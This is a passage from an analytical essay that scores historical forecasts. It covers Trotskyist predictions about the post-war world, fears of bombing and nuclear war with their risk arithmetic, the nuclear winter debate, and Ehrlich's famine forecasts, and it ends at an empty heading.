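The boom had barely begun in 1944 and 1945, so it can't explain why no revolution succeeded then. Cliff thinks one could have. In March 1944, 300,000 workers went on strike in the province of Milan under German occupation, and a year later armed workers held factories across northern Italy. As Nazi rule collapsed in Germany, workers formed more than 500 anti-fascist committees, some of which ran their own police and food supplies. Cliff blames the communist parties for the failure. The French party's leader, Maurice Thorez, helped to disarm the Resistance, and the Italian party's leader, Palmiro Togliatti, joined a royal government under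 one of Mussolini's former marshals. In Germany, the occupying armies, including Stalin's, banned the committees within weeks.

Cliff may overstate how close revolution was. Allied armies were in all three countries, and when communist-led partisans in Greece fought for control of Athens in December 1944, British troops defeated them. Even if Cliff is right, his explanation counts against Trotsky as a forecaster, because Trotsky had expected the communist parties to be among the first victims of the war.

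### Cliff's four failed prognoses

Cliff was a Trotskyist himself and had built a group of about 30 people in Palestine before he came to Britain in 1946. The comfort of a semi-skilled worker's house there amazed him. He noticed that children had shoes and no longer got rickets, and he began to doubt that the final crisis was near.

Cliff lists four of Trotsky's predictions that the post-war world contradicted. Trotsky had expected Stalin's regime to fall, but it expanded into Eastern Europe. He had declared capitalism to be in terminal crisis. He had argued that only the working class could win national independence and land reform in poor countries, but in China Mao Zedong achieved both at the head of a party that Cliff describes as entirely divorced from the workers. And he had expected the Fourth International to become a decisive force by 1948, but its British organisation had about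 400 members in 1946. Cliff treats this last forecast as a consequence of the other three, because the collapse of both Stalinism and reformism would have left the Fourth International without major rivals.

Cliff and his allies had a new theory for each of the first three failures. They explained Stalin's survival by arguing that the Soviet Union was a capitalist country in which the state was the only capitalist. They explained Mao's victory as a revolution that took a different course because the workers were passive. They explained the boom with the theory of the permanent arms economy.

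According to this theory, booms usually end because capitalists hold down wages and put their profits into new factories, so output grows faster than people's ability to buy it, until goods pile up unsold. Suppose capitalists would normally invest 20% of national income, and the government diverts half of that to weapons. Fewer new factories then compete for customers, and the weapons don't have to be sold to consumers. Meanwhile, the arms workers spend their wages on ordinary goods. In Cliff's example, a country with a million people looking for work puts 100,000 of them into arms production. If their spending creates another job for each of them, employment rises by 200,000.

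Cliff thought that arms spending would gradually stop preventing slumps because countries that spend little on arms can invest more in civilian industry. Japan never spent more than 1% of its national income on defence, and its carmakers and shipyards took markets from countries that spent much more. The United States then had to divert money from arms to investment, and slumps returned.

The theory has one partial success. Cliff's early writings forecast that the stability would be temporary, and world growth did fall to 2.6% a year between 1973 and 1990. But he had also suggested that the Soviet Union might be the rival that forced America to cut its military budget, which he later admitted was wrong. Many economists give more weight to freer trade and the American technology that Europe and Japan could copy. Cliff's theory can explain why the countries with small arms budgets grew fastest,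 but these other accounts fit their growth at least as well.

Cliff's list of failures also serves his side of an old quarrel among Trotskyists. He wrote it in the late 1990s as the founder of a tendency opposed to orthodox Trotskyism, and the three failures he treats as basic are the ones his tendency had an answer for. The failures are real, and the orthodox Trotskyists' own documents confirm most of them, but that doesn't make Cliff's replacement theories correct.

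### The test Trotsky set

In *The USSR in War*, Trotsky described what would make him reconsider. If neither the war nor its immediate aftermath brought a revolution in any advanced country, and workers were "thrown back everywhere and on all fronts", he wrote, Marxists would have to consider revising their view of the whole epoch and ask whether the world was entering an age of totalitarian bureaucracy. If workers proved altogether incapable of taking power, Marxists would have to admit that the socialist programme had "ended as a Utopia".

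Few political writers commit themselves to this extent, but the test is weaker than it looks, because Trotsky would fail it only if both conditions were met, and only the first was. No advanced country had a revolution, but workers in Western Europe came out of the war with stronger parties and, before long, higher wages. Trotsky's followers could therefore say that he had passed. Yet his theory had ruled out rising living standards under capitalism. He considered socialism and totalitarian decline as possible outcomes of the war, but not prosperous capitalist democracy.

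In the same article he told his readers not to give up too easily. He wrote that when economic systems are changing, 25 years weigh less than an hour in a man's life. That may be reasonable advice to a revolutionary, but it is hard to reconcile with a test that was to be settled by the end of one war.

His claim about the Soviet Union was much stricter. In 1934 he wrote that if the world's workers stayed passive during a long war, the Soviet Union's internal contradictions would "have to lead" to a capitalist counter-revolution. The Second World War was long and no revolution came in the West, yet in 1945 the Soviet state still owned its factories.

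### "The war is not over"

Trotsky's American followers split in 1940 over whether to keep defending the Soviet Union. James Cannon led the orthodox side, the Socialist Workers Party, and Max Shachtman led the dissidents. Workers' Liberty's *Introduction to "The Two Trotskyisms". Part 2* notes that neither side expected the Soviet Union to survive the war.

In a speech that his party's paper printed on 17 November 1945, Cannon stood by the prediction that the war would decide the fate of the Soviet Union. He said he disagreed only with "some people who carelessly think that the war is over", since in his view it had passed through one stage and was regrouping for the next. Shachtman (1945) replied in *Pre-War Perspectives and Post-War Realities* by quoting three articles from the party's own magazine, printed between May and November of that year, that described the fighting in Europe or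 the Far East, or the whole war, as over.

E. R. Frank, who wrote for that magazine, gave a more serious defence. He granted that the prediction had not come true, but said Trotsky had only expected events to move a little faster than they did. He pointed out that Marx had also expected a workers' revolution soon after 1848, and that Marxists had dismissed critics who treated such mistakes as proof that Marxism was bankrupt.

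Shachtman replied that he was not concerned with a wrong date. Trotsky had said that without a revolution the Soviet economy must revert to capitalism, whether the country won or lost the war. He had derived this from his theory that Soviet officials were a temporary growth rather than a class. Frank's comparison would be fair only if Marx had predicted that feudal lords would get their property back unless workers took power by a certain time. Shachtman had the stronger argument, because Trotsky's theory implied a return to capitalism that did not happen, so something in the theory needed to change.

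Shachtman set a less strict test for his own hopes. He thought Soviet officials were a new ruling class, but he still held that the world's rulers had shown only that they could delay the workers' struggle. He thought revolution would stop being a prospect only if society collapsed into barbarism, so almost no series of defeats could count against his hopes.

In April 1946 delegates from the Fourth International's national sections agreed on a forecast and published it as *The New Imperialist Peace and the Building of the Parties* (1946). They saw no reason to expect "a new epoch of capitalist stabilization and development". They predicted that continental Europe would stay close to stagnation, while America would have a brief boom and then a worse crisis than that of 1929 to 1933. They thought that only revolution could save the Soviet Union from "an early and fatal end", and that France's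 parliamentary system could end only in dictatorship or revolution. The French system ended in 1958, when Charles de Gaulle returned to power and founded another democratic republic. The delegates acknowledged that they had expected more from the European masses during the war, but they admitted error only about the "tempo" of events. In a manifesto from the same conference, the Fourth International warned that without revolution another world war was certain, this time with atomic weapons.

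Some members objected. *Economic Perspectives* (1946), published in Workers' International News, proposed an amendment to the economic forecast, though it too began by describing an epoch of "definite capitalist decline". In 1947 Cliff published an attack on Ernest Mandel, a leading member of the International, who had just written that there could be no more booms on a world scale.

The Fourth International (1948) nevertheless maintained at its congress in April that the 1946 conference had "correctly analyzed" the changes brought by the war. Three months later, however, Cannon's party, the Socialist Workers Party (1948), admitted that its own forecast of an American collapse had "failed to materialize". It explained that rearmament had interrupted the coming depression, and warned that the depression would be worse if rearmament stopped. This account would have fitted either prosperity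 or a slump. The party was more definite about the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme, which it said could not give capitalist Europe health or lasting stability, but Western Europe's economy then grew for a quarter of a century.

The leaders could also change their minds quickly. In April 1948 they classed communist Yugoslavia as a capitalist police dictatorship. When its ruler, Josip Broz Tito, fell out with Stalin that June, they wrote to his party within days to praise the "Yugoslav Socialist Revolution". Juan Posadas, an Argentinian who led a breakaway International, made the most extreme predictions. In 1962 his conference declared that atomic war was inevitable, that it might destroy half of humanity and that capitalism would last less than ten years.

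### The dispute over 1991

The Soviet collapse gave orthodox Trotskyists a reason to argue that Trotsky had named the right alternatives and was wrong only about the timing. Frank had insisted in 1945 that the Soviet Union could only go forward to socialism or back to capitalism. The newspaper Workers Hammer, introducing a wartime speech by Cannon, calls the events of 1991 and 1992 a "capitalist counterrevolution" that followed decades of Stalinist mismanagement.

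Cliff rejected this description because he thought the Soviet Union was already capitalist. In his view, 1991 replaced one form of capitalism with another. He claimed that his theory explained both the regime's long stability and its "eventual demise", but anyone who uses one theory to explain both needs to say when to expect each.

How much credit Trotsky deserves depends on how long a forecast has to come true, because predicting that a dictatorship will fall within half a century is not much of a risk. If a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year, it has about a 10% chance of falling within five years and about a 65% chance of falling within 52 years, the time between Trotsky's article and the Soviet collapse.

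The Soviet Union also fell in a different way than Trotsky predicted. He expected war to bring the regime down, through invasion or a counter-revolution set off by the strain of war. In 1933 he had argued that capitalists could not regain power peacefully, just as workers could not win it peacefully. But the regime fell in 1991, after 46 years without a world war, following reforms that its own leader had begun, and there was little fighting in Moscow that year. Trotsky's claim that officials wanted to become owners fits these events much better than his prediction about war.

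It seems fairest to judge the two claims separately. The forecast that the regime would not outlast the war without a revolution was wrong. The claim that the officials' rule was a passing stage, which might end in capitalism, came true. The second outcome counts against Bruno R., who thought rule by such officials was about to replace capitalism everywhere, but it counts less against anyone who simply expected the Soviet Union to last a few more decades.

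### Popper and the laws of history

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that forecasts like Trotsky's were bound to be unreliable. He used the term "historicism" for the belief that social science should discover the laws of history and use them to predict its course. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will know in future, he reasoned, because anyone who could would know it already.

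Popper conceded that this argument allows limited predictions about what will happen under stated conditions. The argument is also weaker against predictions of events that don't depend much on new knowledge. Trotsky, for example, needed no knowledge of future science to foresee that Hitler would go to war.

Another of Popper's arguments, that trends are not laws, fits Trotsky's mistake more closely. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, but a trend depends on circumstances and can reverse when they change, even if it has lasted for centuries. Trotsky had watched 25 years of war, slump and dictatorship, and he mistook that trend for the law of a dying system.

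Popper also complained that when Marx's predictions failed, his followers reinterpreted the theory and the evidence to make them agree, which saved the theory but made it untestable. Cannon's claim that the war was still going on is a very clear example of this.

Marxists reply that Popper misunderstands what their forecasts are for. An article on the Trotskyist news site WSWS says that a perspective sets a political direction for an entire epoch and is not a "promissory note" to be cashed on its due date. It cites one of Trotsky's last statements, in which he told his followers to prepare for "long years, if not decades" of wars and uprisings, which shows that he didn't always expect a quick victory. But Western Europe did not have decades of wars and uprisings either, and a forecast with no deadline can't be used as evidence that the forecaster was reliable.

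Cliff instead argues that Marxism has to change with experience and dies when it stops changing. This answers Popper's complaint about untestable theories, as long as people give up the parts that fail. Trotsky's statement that historical forecasts are always conditional also helps, but it can't excuse his failed forecast about the Soviet Union, because the conditions he set were met.

### Believers after a failed prophecy

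Cliff compares the Trotskyists of 1946 to thirsty people in a desert who see water that isn't there. They had lived through years of persecution and isolation, and he thinks the truth was too painful for them. He doubts he would have seen the truth himself if he had belonged to the British organisation, where he would have felt pressure to conform.

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, seems to support him. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. The researchers and their assistants secretly joined the group. Martin's followers expected a flying saucer to rescue them, and some had given up jobs or possessions. No saucer came, and before dawn Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had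 called off the flood. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers and looking for converts.

Festinger's explanation was that people suffer when the facts contradict a belief they have made sacrifices for. They can ease the discomfort by winning others over, as long as fellow believers support them. The book reports that members who waited for the flood alone were more likely to lose their faith.

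Thomas Kelly disputes the story in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025). He draws on newly opened archives to argue that Martin recanted, that her group soon broke up and stopped seeking converts, and that the researchers knew their account was false. He also accuses them of manipulating the group, in which Riecken posed as a spiritual authority. Studies done after *When Prophecy Fails* had already given mixed results. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a religious group that had spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. Its members kept their faith when no attack came, but they did not seek converts.

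Festinger's book is therefore poor evidence of what the Trotskyists thought. Their own publications are better, and they show several responses: Cannon denied the facts, Frank blamed the timing, and Shachtman and Cliff gave up part of the theory but kept the goal. But people who lose their faith altogether tend to leave a movement and stop writing for its magazines, so the magazines make believers look more stubborn than they were. James Burnham, who had led the American dissidents alongside Shachtman, abandoned Marxism in 1940, before anyone knew how the war would end.

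## Predictions that new weapons would end civilisation

Trotsky expected the next war to destroy capitalism. Many people who wanted to keep capitalism expected the war to destroy civilisation as well, and they feared the bomber most. Stanley Baldwin, the leader of Britain's Conservatives, gave the best-known statement of this fear in a House of Commons debate on disarmament on 10 November 1932. He held a cabinet post below prime minister at the time, according to Airminded, a blog on the history of air power, though he is often described as prime minister. He had held that office before and would hold it again.

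### The fear of bombing

According to Hansard (1932), the official record of Parliament, Baldwin predicted that European civilisation would be "wiped out" when the next war came. He said that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombs, because "the bomber will always get through". To defend one town, fighters would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, perhaps full of cloud, for aircraft flying at 20,000 feet or higher. He concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours. He also said that a town within range of an airfield could be bombed in the first five minutes of a war, and that all conventions would break down in wartime.

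Baldwin left one way to escape this. He said that if the young men who flew the aircraft came to see bombing as evil, they could get rid of it. In the same debate, according to Palladium, the future prime minister Clement Attlee warned that civilisation would be wiped out unless air warfare was restrained. Nobody restrained it, so both men's conditions were met and we can score their forecasts.

Baldwin correctly predicted that bombers would get through and that countries would bomb each other's cities, but he wrongly thought defence was hopeless because he did not foresee radar. British scientists began testing it in 1935, and it helped fighter pilots find the bombers. In 1936 an MP asked Baldwin, who was prime minister again, whether better defences had falsified his statement. Hansard's *Air Defence* records his reply that there had been "valuable progress" but that it would not be in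 the public interest to say more. In 1940 radar and fighters inflicted losses that Germany could not sustain in daylight raids, though they stopped few of the bombers that came at night. The mass raids on London began a year into the war, not in the first five minutes. The main armies in Europe also kept to the ban on using poison gas against each other, although Baldwin had given it as an example of a convention that war would break.

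The British government made more precise forecasts in private. Richard Titmuss, the official historian of Britain's wartime social services, traces them in *The Expected Consequences*. In 1924 the Air Staff assumed, based on the German raids of 1917 and 1918, that each ton of bombs would kill or injure fifty people. Officials then multiplied this number by ever higher estimates of the tonnage Germany could drop. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure came from. That year a committee assumed that an attack lasting sixty days would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. After raids on Barcelona in March 1938, in which 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, the Air Raid Precautions Department raised the figure to 72 casualties per ton.

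Officials planned around these numbers. The Home Office expected to bury people in mass graves because coffins would need 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. A group of leading psychiatrists expected mental casualties to outnumber physical ones by three to one, which meant three or four million cases of panic and hysteria within six months.

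*Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of Titmuss's history, compares the forecasts with what happened.

| | Expected before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities in 1940–41 |
| Bombs dropped on London | Close to 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that in the whole war, leaving out flying bombs and rockets |
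| Houses destroyed in Britain | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |

The biggest mistake was overestimating how many casualties each ton of bombs would cause. At fifty casualties a ton, 36,000 tons would cause 1.8 million casualties. Germany dropped about 71,000 tons on Britain over the whole war, nearly twice as much, but killed a tenth as many people as the committee had assumed.

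Precautions may have prevented some of those deaths. Evacuation and shelters saved lives, and casualty rates were much lower even a few miles from the centre of London. But Titmuss also attributes the error to poor research, uncritical use of the 1917–18 evidence and an exaggerated idea of German strength, and nobody can say how many lives the precautions saved. The verdict on the forecast of 600,000 deaths should therefore be "did not happen", with some credit for the warning.

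The same officials had thought much more about deaths and panic than about homelessness, which they underestimated. A ton of bombs damaged more houses than they had expected, and for every civilian killed, 35 were bombed out of their homes. By June 1941 bombing had made about 2.25 million people homeless, and the authorities were not ready for them.

Germany and Japan suffered far more from bombing than Britain did, with Allied raids killing several hundred thousand people in each country. People who predicted that the next war would destroy cities and kill huge numbers of civilians were right, but Baldwin's forecast that it would wipe out civilisation was wrong. The survivors rebuilt, and according to Palladium, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki took only about a decade to exceed their pre-war populations.

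### Atomic bombs and the Doomsday Clock

The atomic bomb, a much more powerful weapon, revived Baldwin's prediction. In *One World or None* (1946), a bestselling collection of essays, scientists including Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer explained what the bomb could do and argued for international control. The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe argued in their chapter that other countries could build a bomb within several years, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. According to another chapter, there was no defence against atomic attack, which is still largely true of an attack by a major power. The forecast in the title has been less successful, since the world has neither united nor ended, though the title gave no date.

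In February 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described on American radio how someone might kill everybody on Earth. A hydrogen bomb wrapped in a suitable metal, such as cobalt, would turn the metal into radioactive dust that stayed dangerous for years, and enough such bombs could poison the whole atmosphere. Ben Landau-Taylor, writing in Palladium, objects that winds would spread the dust too unevenly to cover the planet, and notes that nobody ever built a cobalt bomb. Szilard was describing what would be possible, so the absence of cobalt bombs counts only against people who took his warning as a prediction.

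C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a physicist, made a much riskier claim in December 1960. He told a meeting of American scientists that if there was no agreement on nuclear tests and the arms race went on, China and several other countries would have the bomb within six years. He said some of those bombs would go off within ten years at most, and called this a "certainty".

China tested its first bomb in 1964, well within Snow's deadline. But between his forecast and the end of 1970, no country used a nuclear weapon in war and there was no accidental nuclear explosion. The closest case was probably the crash of an American bomber near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, when all but one of the safety devices on one of its hydrogen bombs failed or were bypassed. In two later crashes, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the ordinary explosives in some of the bombs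 went off without a nuclear explosion. The 1963 agreement between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to stop testing in the atmosphere is a weak defence of the forecast. It meant that Snow's condition was not fully met, but the three countries kept testing underground and the arms race continued. If "certainty" is read as 95%, his forecast has a Brier score of 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1.

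The Doomsday Clock is more famous than any of these forecasts, but it can't be scored for accuracy. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the American bomb project, put the clock on its cover in 1947 to show how close humanity was to destroying itself. The artist set it at seven minutes to midnight because she thought that looked good. The magazine moved it back to 17 minutes in 1991, as the Cold War was ending, and since 2023 it has stood at 90 seconds or less.

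The Doomsday Clock is best understood as a group of experts' opinion about whether things are getting better or worse. Their opinion may be well informed, but a minute on the clock does not correspond to any probability or length of time. The clock didn't move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which began and ended too quickly for the editors to react. The fact that the catastrophe represented by midnight has not happened in 79 years doesn't show that the experts were wrong.

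### What 81 years without nuclear war prove

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. To see how much this proves, suppose the risk of nuclear war is *r* every year. The chance of getting through 81 years without one is then (1 − *r*)⁸¹.

| Annual risk | Chance of no nuclear war from 1945 to 2026 | Chance of at least one in the next 50 years at the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
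| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 2% | 19% | 64% |
| 5% | Under 2% | 92% |

Anyone who thought the risk was 5% a year or more was very probably wrong. Snow's claim implied a much higher risk, since a 95% chance of an explosion within ten years works out at about 26% a year. But if the risk were 1% a year, we would get through these 81 years almost half the time. The usual statistical standard is to reject a hypothesis if it gave the result less than a 5% chance, so we can't rule out any constant risk below about 3.6% a year.

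The long peace slightly favours the lower figures. It is about twice as likely if the annual risk of nuclear war is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 1%. Someone who began by thinking these two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 68%. That is a reason to worry less, but it would be strange to feel safe. There is still a 32% chance that the annual risk is 1%, which would mean a 39% chance of nuclear war in the next half-century.

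The real risk has surely varied and was probably much higher in October 1962 than in 1995, so the figures in the table are best read as averages. The calculation also can't show why there was no war, because deterrence, treaties and luck would all produce the same 81 years without one.

An observation selection effect also distorts the record, because only survivors can look back at it. This matters little for nuclear war in general, since most such wars would leave many people alive to record them. It matters much more for a war that would kill everybody, because every surviving observer would see a history without one, however lucky they were to survive.

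### Two near misses

Near misses are another way to estimate the risk, because they are more common than wars. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted and out of contact with Moscow, thought war might already have begun, and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. According to Orlov, Savitsky calmed down after talking to Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, and brought the submarine to the surface.

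Svetlana Savranskaya compared the recollections of several Soviet submariners in *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005). Some officers from the other submarines doubted that Savitsky came close to firing. In his own account, from 1997, Arkhipov placed the danger at a different moment, when the submarine had surfaced and American aircraft were firing past it. All of these men were recalling events from more than thirty years earlier. The submarine had a nuclear torpedo and the Americans were harassing it without knowing this, but it is unclear how close Savitsky came to using it.

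The second case took place on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the system, which was new. The satellites had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

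Petrov is often called the man who saved the world. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed this, saying that no decision to launch could have rested on a single warning system without confirmation from ground radar and other sources. The mission had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Soviet Union did have such radars, and they would have detected nothing. However, they could detect missiles only in the last part of their flight, which would have left the leadership a few minutes to decide. Relations were also very bad that month, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

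If each of these two incidents had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war, together they add about 0.25% a year to the average risk since 1945. If each had a 50% chance, they add about 1.2%. Surviving for 81 years is compatible with both estimates, so it can't show which is right. There were other false alarms and accidents, so even the lower figure may be too low. But each crisis that people defused is also some evidence that officers and procedures work under pressure, so a near miss did not necessarily have a 50% chance of leading to war.

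### Nuclear winter

Some scientists argued in the 1980s that a nuclear war could kill more people through cold and hunger than through blast and radiation. In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in *Science*. It started a fierce debate that lasted for the rest of the decade, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024).

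In the predicted chain of events, burning cities produce black soot, which hot air carries upwards. Sunlight warms the soot, which heats the air around it and rises further, a process called self-lofting. If the soot reaches the stratosphere, it is above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, so it can block sunlight for months or years. In *Climate and Smoke*, Turco, Toon and colleagues summarise the original projections that land would cool by an average of 10 to 25°C, and continental interiors by as much as 30 to 35°C.

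This warning can't be scored because it depends on a large nuclear war, which has never happened. But parts of the predicted chain of events can be tested without one, and in 1991 the scientists who issued the warning tried to predict what the same kind of smoke would do elsewhere.

Iraq had occupied Kuwait and threatened to set fire to its oil wells. On 22 January 1991, as the first wells burned, Sagan told American television viewers that he expected effects like those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which led to a year without a summer. Zimmer (1992), writing in *Discover*, quotes him as saying that crop failures seemed "to be in the cards" for South Asia. A week later, *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, warned that smoke might cover 20 to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere and that a single night of frost could destroy the Asian rice crop. The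 article admitted that this was not certain, but called the danger to the food supply of hundreds of millions of people likely enough to affect war plans.

More wells burned than this forecast required. Iraq had threatened 363, and firefighters eventually had to put out about 650 fires. Temperatures in Kuwait sometimes fell 20 degrees Fahrenheit below normal, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record. But the monsoon came, and the smoke caused no famine. The firefighters' speed can't explain this, because they put out the last fire in November, after the monsoon season had ended.

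Other scientists had predicted the outcome correctly. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reports that the British Meteorological Office and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, expected only a small effect on global temperatures. That February the atmospheric chemist Sherwood Rowland told the Los Angeles Times that most scientists did not expect worldwide effects. It would therefore be unfair to blame climate scientists in general for the mistake Sagan and his colleagues made.

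The smoke would have had to climb seven or eight miles to cause a nuclear winter, but it never rose above three or four, according to *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992). Zimmer reports that the soot was only about half as dark as expected, so it absorbed less sunlight and rose less. It also mixed with water, which the modellers had assumed it would repel, so rain probably removed it sooner.

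Turco replied that comparisons with nuclear winter were "irrelevant" because the fires made less than 1% as much smoke as a full nuclear war. He has a point, since hundreds of separate wells don't produce the huge updraught of a burning city. But his group had used the methods of the 1983 model to make the Kuwait forecast, so it was inconsistent to dismiss the comparison afterwards.

### The dispute over soot

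From 2007, university scientists returned to the subject with better climate models. Their most common scenarios are a war between India and Pakistan that puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and one between the United States and Russia that puts 150 million tonnes there. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), these scientists found that the larger war could cool the Earth at least as much as the coldest part of the last ice age. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) takes both scenarios from earlier simulations and estimates that even the smaller war would cause thousands of extra deaths through ultraviolet radiation.

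All of these studies start from an assumed amount of soot. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, tried to calculate it in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018). They simulated the fires and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it, so a war between India and Pakistan would probably not cause a nuclear winter. Several of the university scientists objected that the simulation was based on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a crowded Asian city.

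Each camp suspects the other's motives. Landau-Taylor says that activists created the models to frighten world leaders. Ross argues that the weapons laboratories benefit from a nuclear strategy that severe cooling would make suicidal. Both may be right, but we can't infer from either camp's motives how high the smoke would rise.

The most recent full assessment is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered. The committee reviewed existing research without running any models of its own, and it left out radioactive fallout. It found that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but understand much less about how cities would burn, what the smoke would contain and how high it would rise. It also noted that the wars plausible today involve far fewer warheads than those studied in the 1980s. Its largest scenario has 2,000,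 while many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands. The committee did not say how likely a nuclear winter is. A United Nations panel is expected to publish its own study in 2027.

Landau-Taylor claims that the nuclear winter models "have not held up well to empirical verification", and gives two examples. He is right that smoke from the Kuwait oil fires did not rise as predicted. Smoke from the 2017 Canadian wildfires did reach the stratosphere, but he says it disappeared much faster than the models predicted.

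The second example is only half right. *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere to form a persistent plume* (Yu and colleagues, 2019) found that the lifetime of that smoke was about 40% shorter than a standard model predicted. But the smoke also rose from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months because sunlight heated the soot in it, and satellites could still see it more than eight months later. This is the same process that had failed in Kuwait. The paper concluded that the smoke faded early because chemical reactions destroyed its organic matter, which made up about 98% of it. Smoke from a burning city may contain a much larger share of black soot, which these reactions would not remove as quickly, though the National Academies call this share highly uncertain.

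These two cases show that the modellers of the 1980s were wrong about how dark some smoke is and how easily rain removes it, and that a later model was wrong about how long smoke lasts. They don't show that the soot from a hundred burning cities would stay low, or that the Earth would stay warm if it rose. Landau-Taylor has good evidence against the early numbers, but he overstates it when he treats the theory as refuted.

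## Predictions of famine and exhausted resources

Other writers have predicted disaster even without a nuclear war, arguing that growing populations and industries would run out of food and raw materials.

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, argued in 1798 that an unchecked population doubles about every 25 years while the food supply grows by only a fixed amount in that time, so hunger and disease must eventually hold population back. He didn't account for lasting growth in crop yields or foresee that richer people would choose to have fewer children. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons noted that British coal use was growing by about 3.5% a year, which would take it from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2.6 billion in 1961. He concluded that this growth had to stop because miners would have to dig ever deeper, making coal too expensive for Britain to keep its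 industrial lead. Britain mined under 200 million tons in 1961, partly because oil had begun to replace coal, which Jevons had doubted it could do. According to Palladium, the "coal question" worried intellectuals but made almost no impression on the public.

### Ehrlich's forecast of famine

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, reached a far larger public with *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife Anne. The Ehrlichs open the book by declaring that the battle to feed humanity is over. They predict that hundreds of millions of people will starve in the 1970s despite any crash programmes, and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) reports that he died in March 2026, aged 93.

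An earlier article by Ehrlich, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), predicted that the famines would come by 1985. A later passage in the book, quoted by the Christian advocacy group American Vision, is slightly more cautious, attributing to "the pessimists" the view that massive famines would come "certainly by the early 1980's" and advising readers to plan as if the pessimists were right. Ehrlich also sketched three scenarios for the next fifteen years or so. One ended in nuclear war and another in a pandemic, and even in the mildest, hundreds of millions of people starved.

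The table compares the forecast with the record. The food figures come from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Estimates of famine deaths vary widely, especially for Cambodia in the 1970s and North Korea in the 1990s.

| Decade | Deaths in famines | Food supply per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | More than 10 million, nearly all in China | 2,358 kcal (1964–66) |
| 1970s | 2 to 4 million | 2,435 kcal (1974–76) |
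| 1980s | 1 to 2 million | 2,655 kcal (1984–86) |
| 1990s | 1 to 4 million | 2,803 kcal (1997–99) |

Famines killed perhaps 3 to 6 million people in the 1970s and 1980s together, at most 3% of 200 million, the lowest reading of Ehrlich's "hundreds of millions". His fears for particular regions had more basis. Food supply per person in South Asia was slightly lower in the mid-1970s than a decade earlier, and in sub-Saharan Africa it barely rose until the 1990s.

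Even the famines that happened fit his theory badly. The economist Amartya Sen later found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, when people starved there, than in the years before and after. Farm labourers had lost wages because of floods just as the price of rice rose sharply, so they couldn't buy the food that was available. Most of the other large famines of these decades followed wars or government policies.

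The forecast failed mainly because farmers grew much more food. Plant breeders led by Norman Borlaug had developed short-stemmed wheat that, given enough fertiliser and water, could grow heavy heads of grain without falling over. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Worldwide, a hectare of cereals now yields about three times as much as in 1961. The grain trade also grew several-fold, which made it easier for a country to import grain after a bad harvest.

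Birth rates fell too. Women had about five children on average in the late 1960s and now have a little over two. Stewart Brand, once a disciple of Ehrlich's, says in a video described in Planetizen's *Whatever Happened to the Population Bomb?* that people averted the crisis by moving to cities and escaping poverty. He may be right in the long run, but smaller families can't explain why the predicted famines didn't happen in the 1970s and early 1980s. The world's population in 1985 was close to what demographers had projected in the late 1960s, so there were about as many people to feed as Ehrlich had expected.

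### Ehrlich's defence

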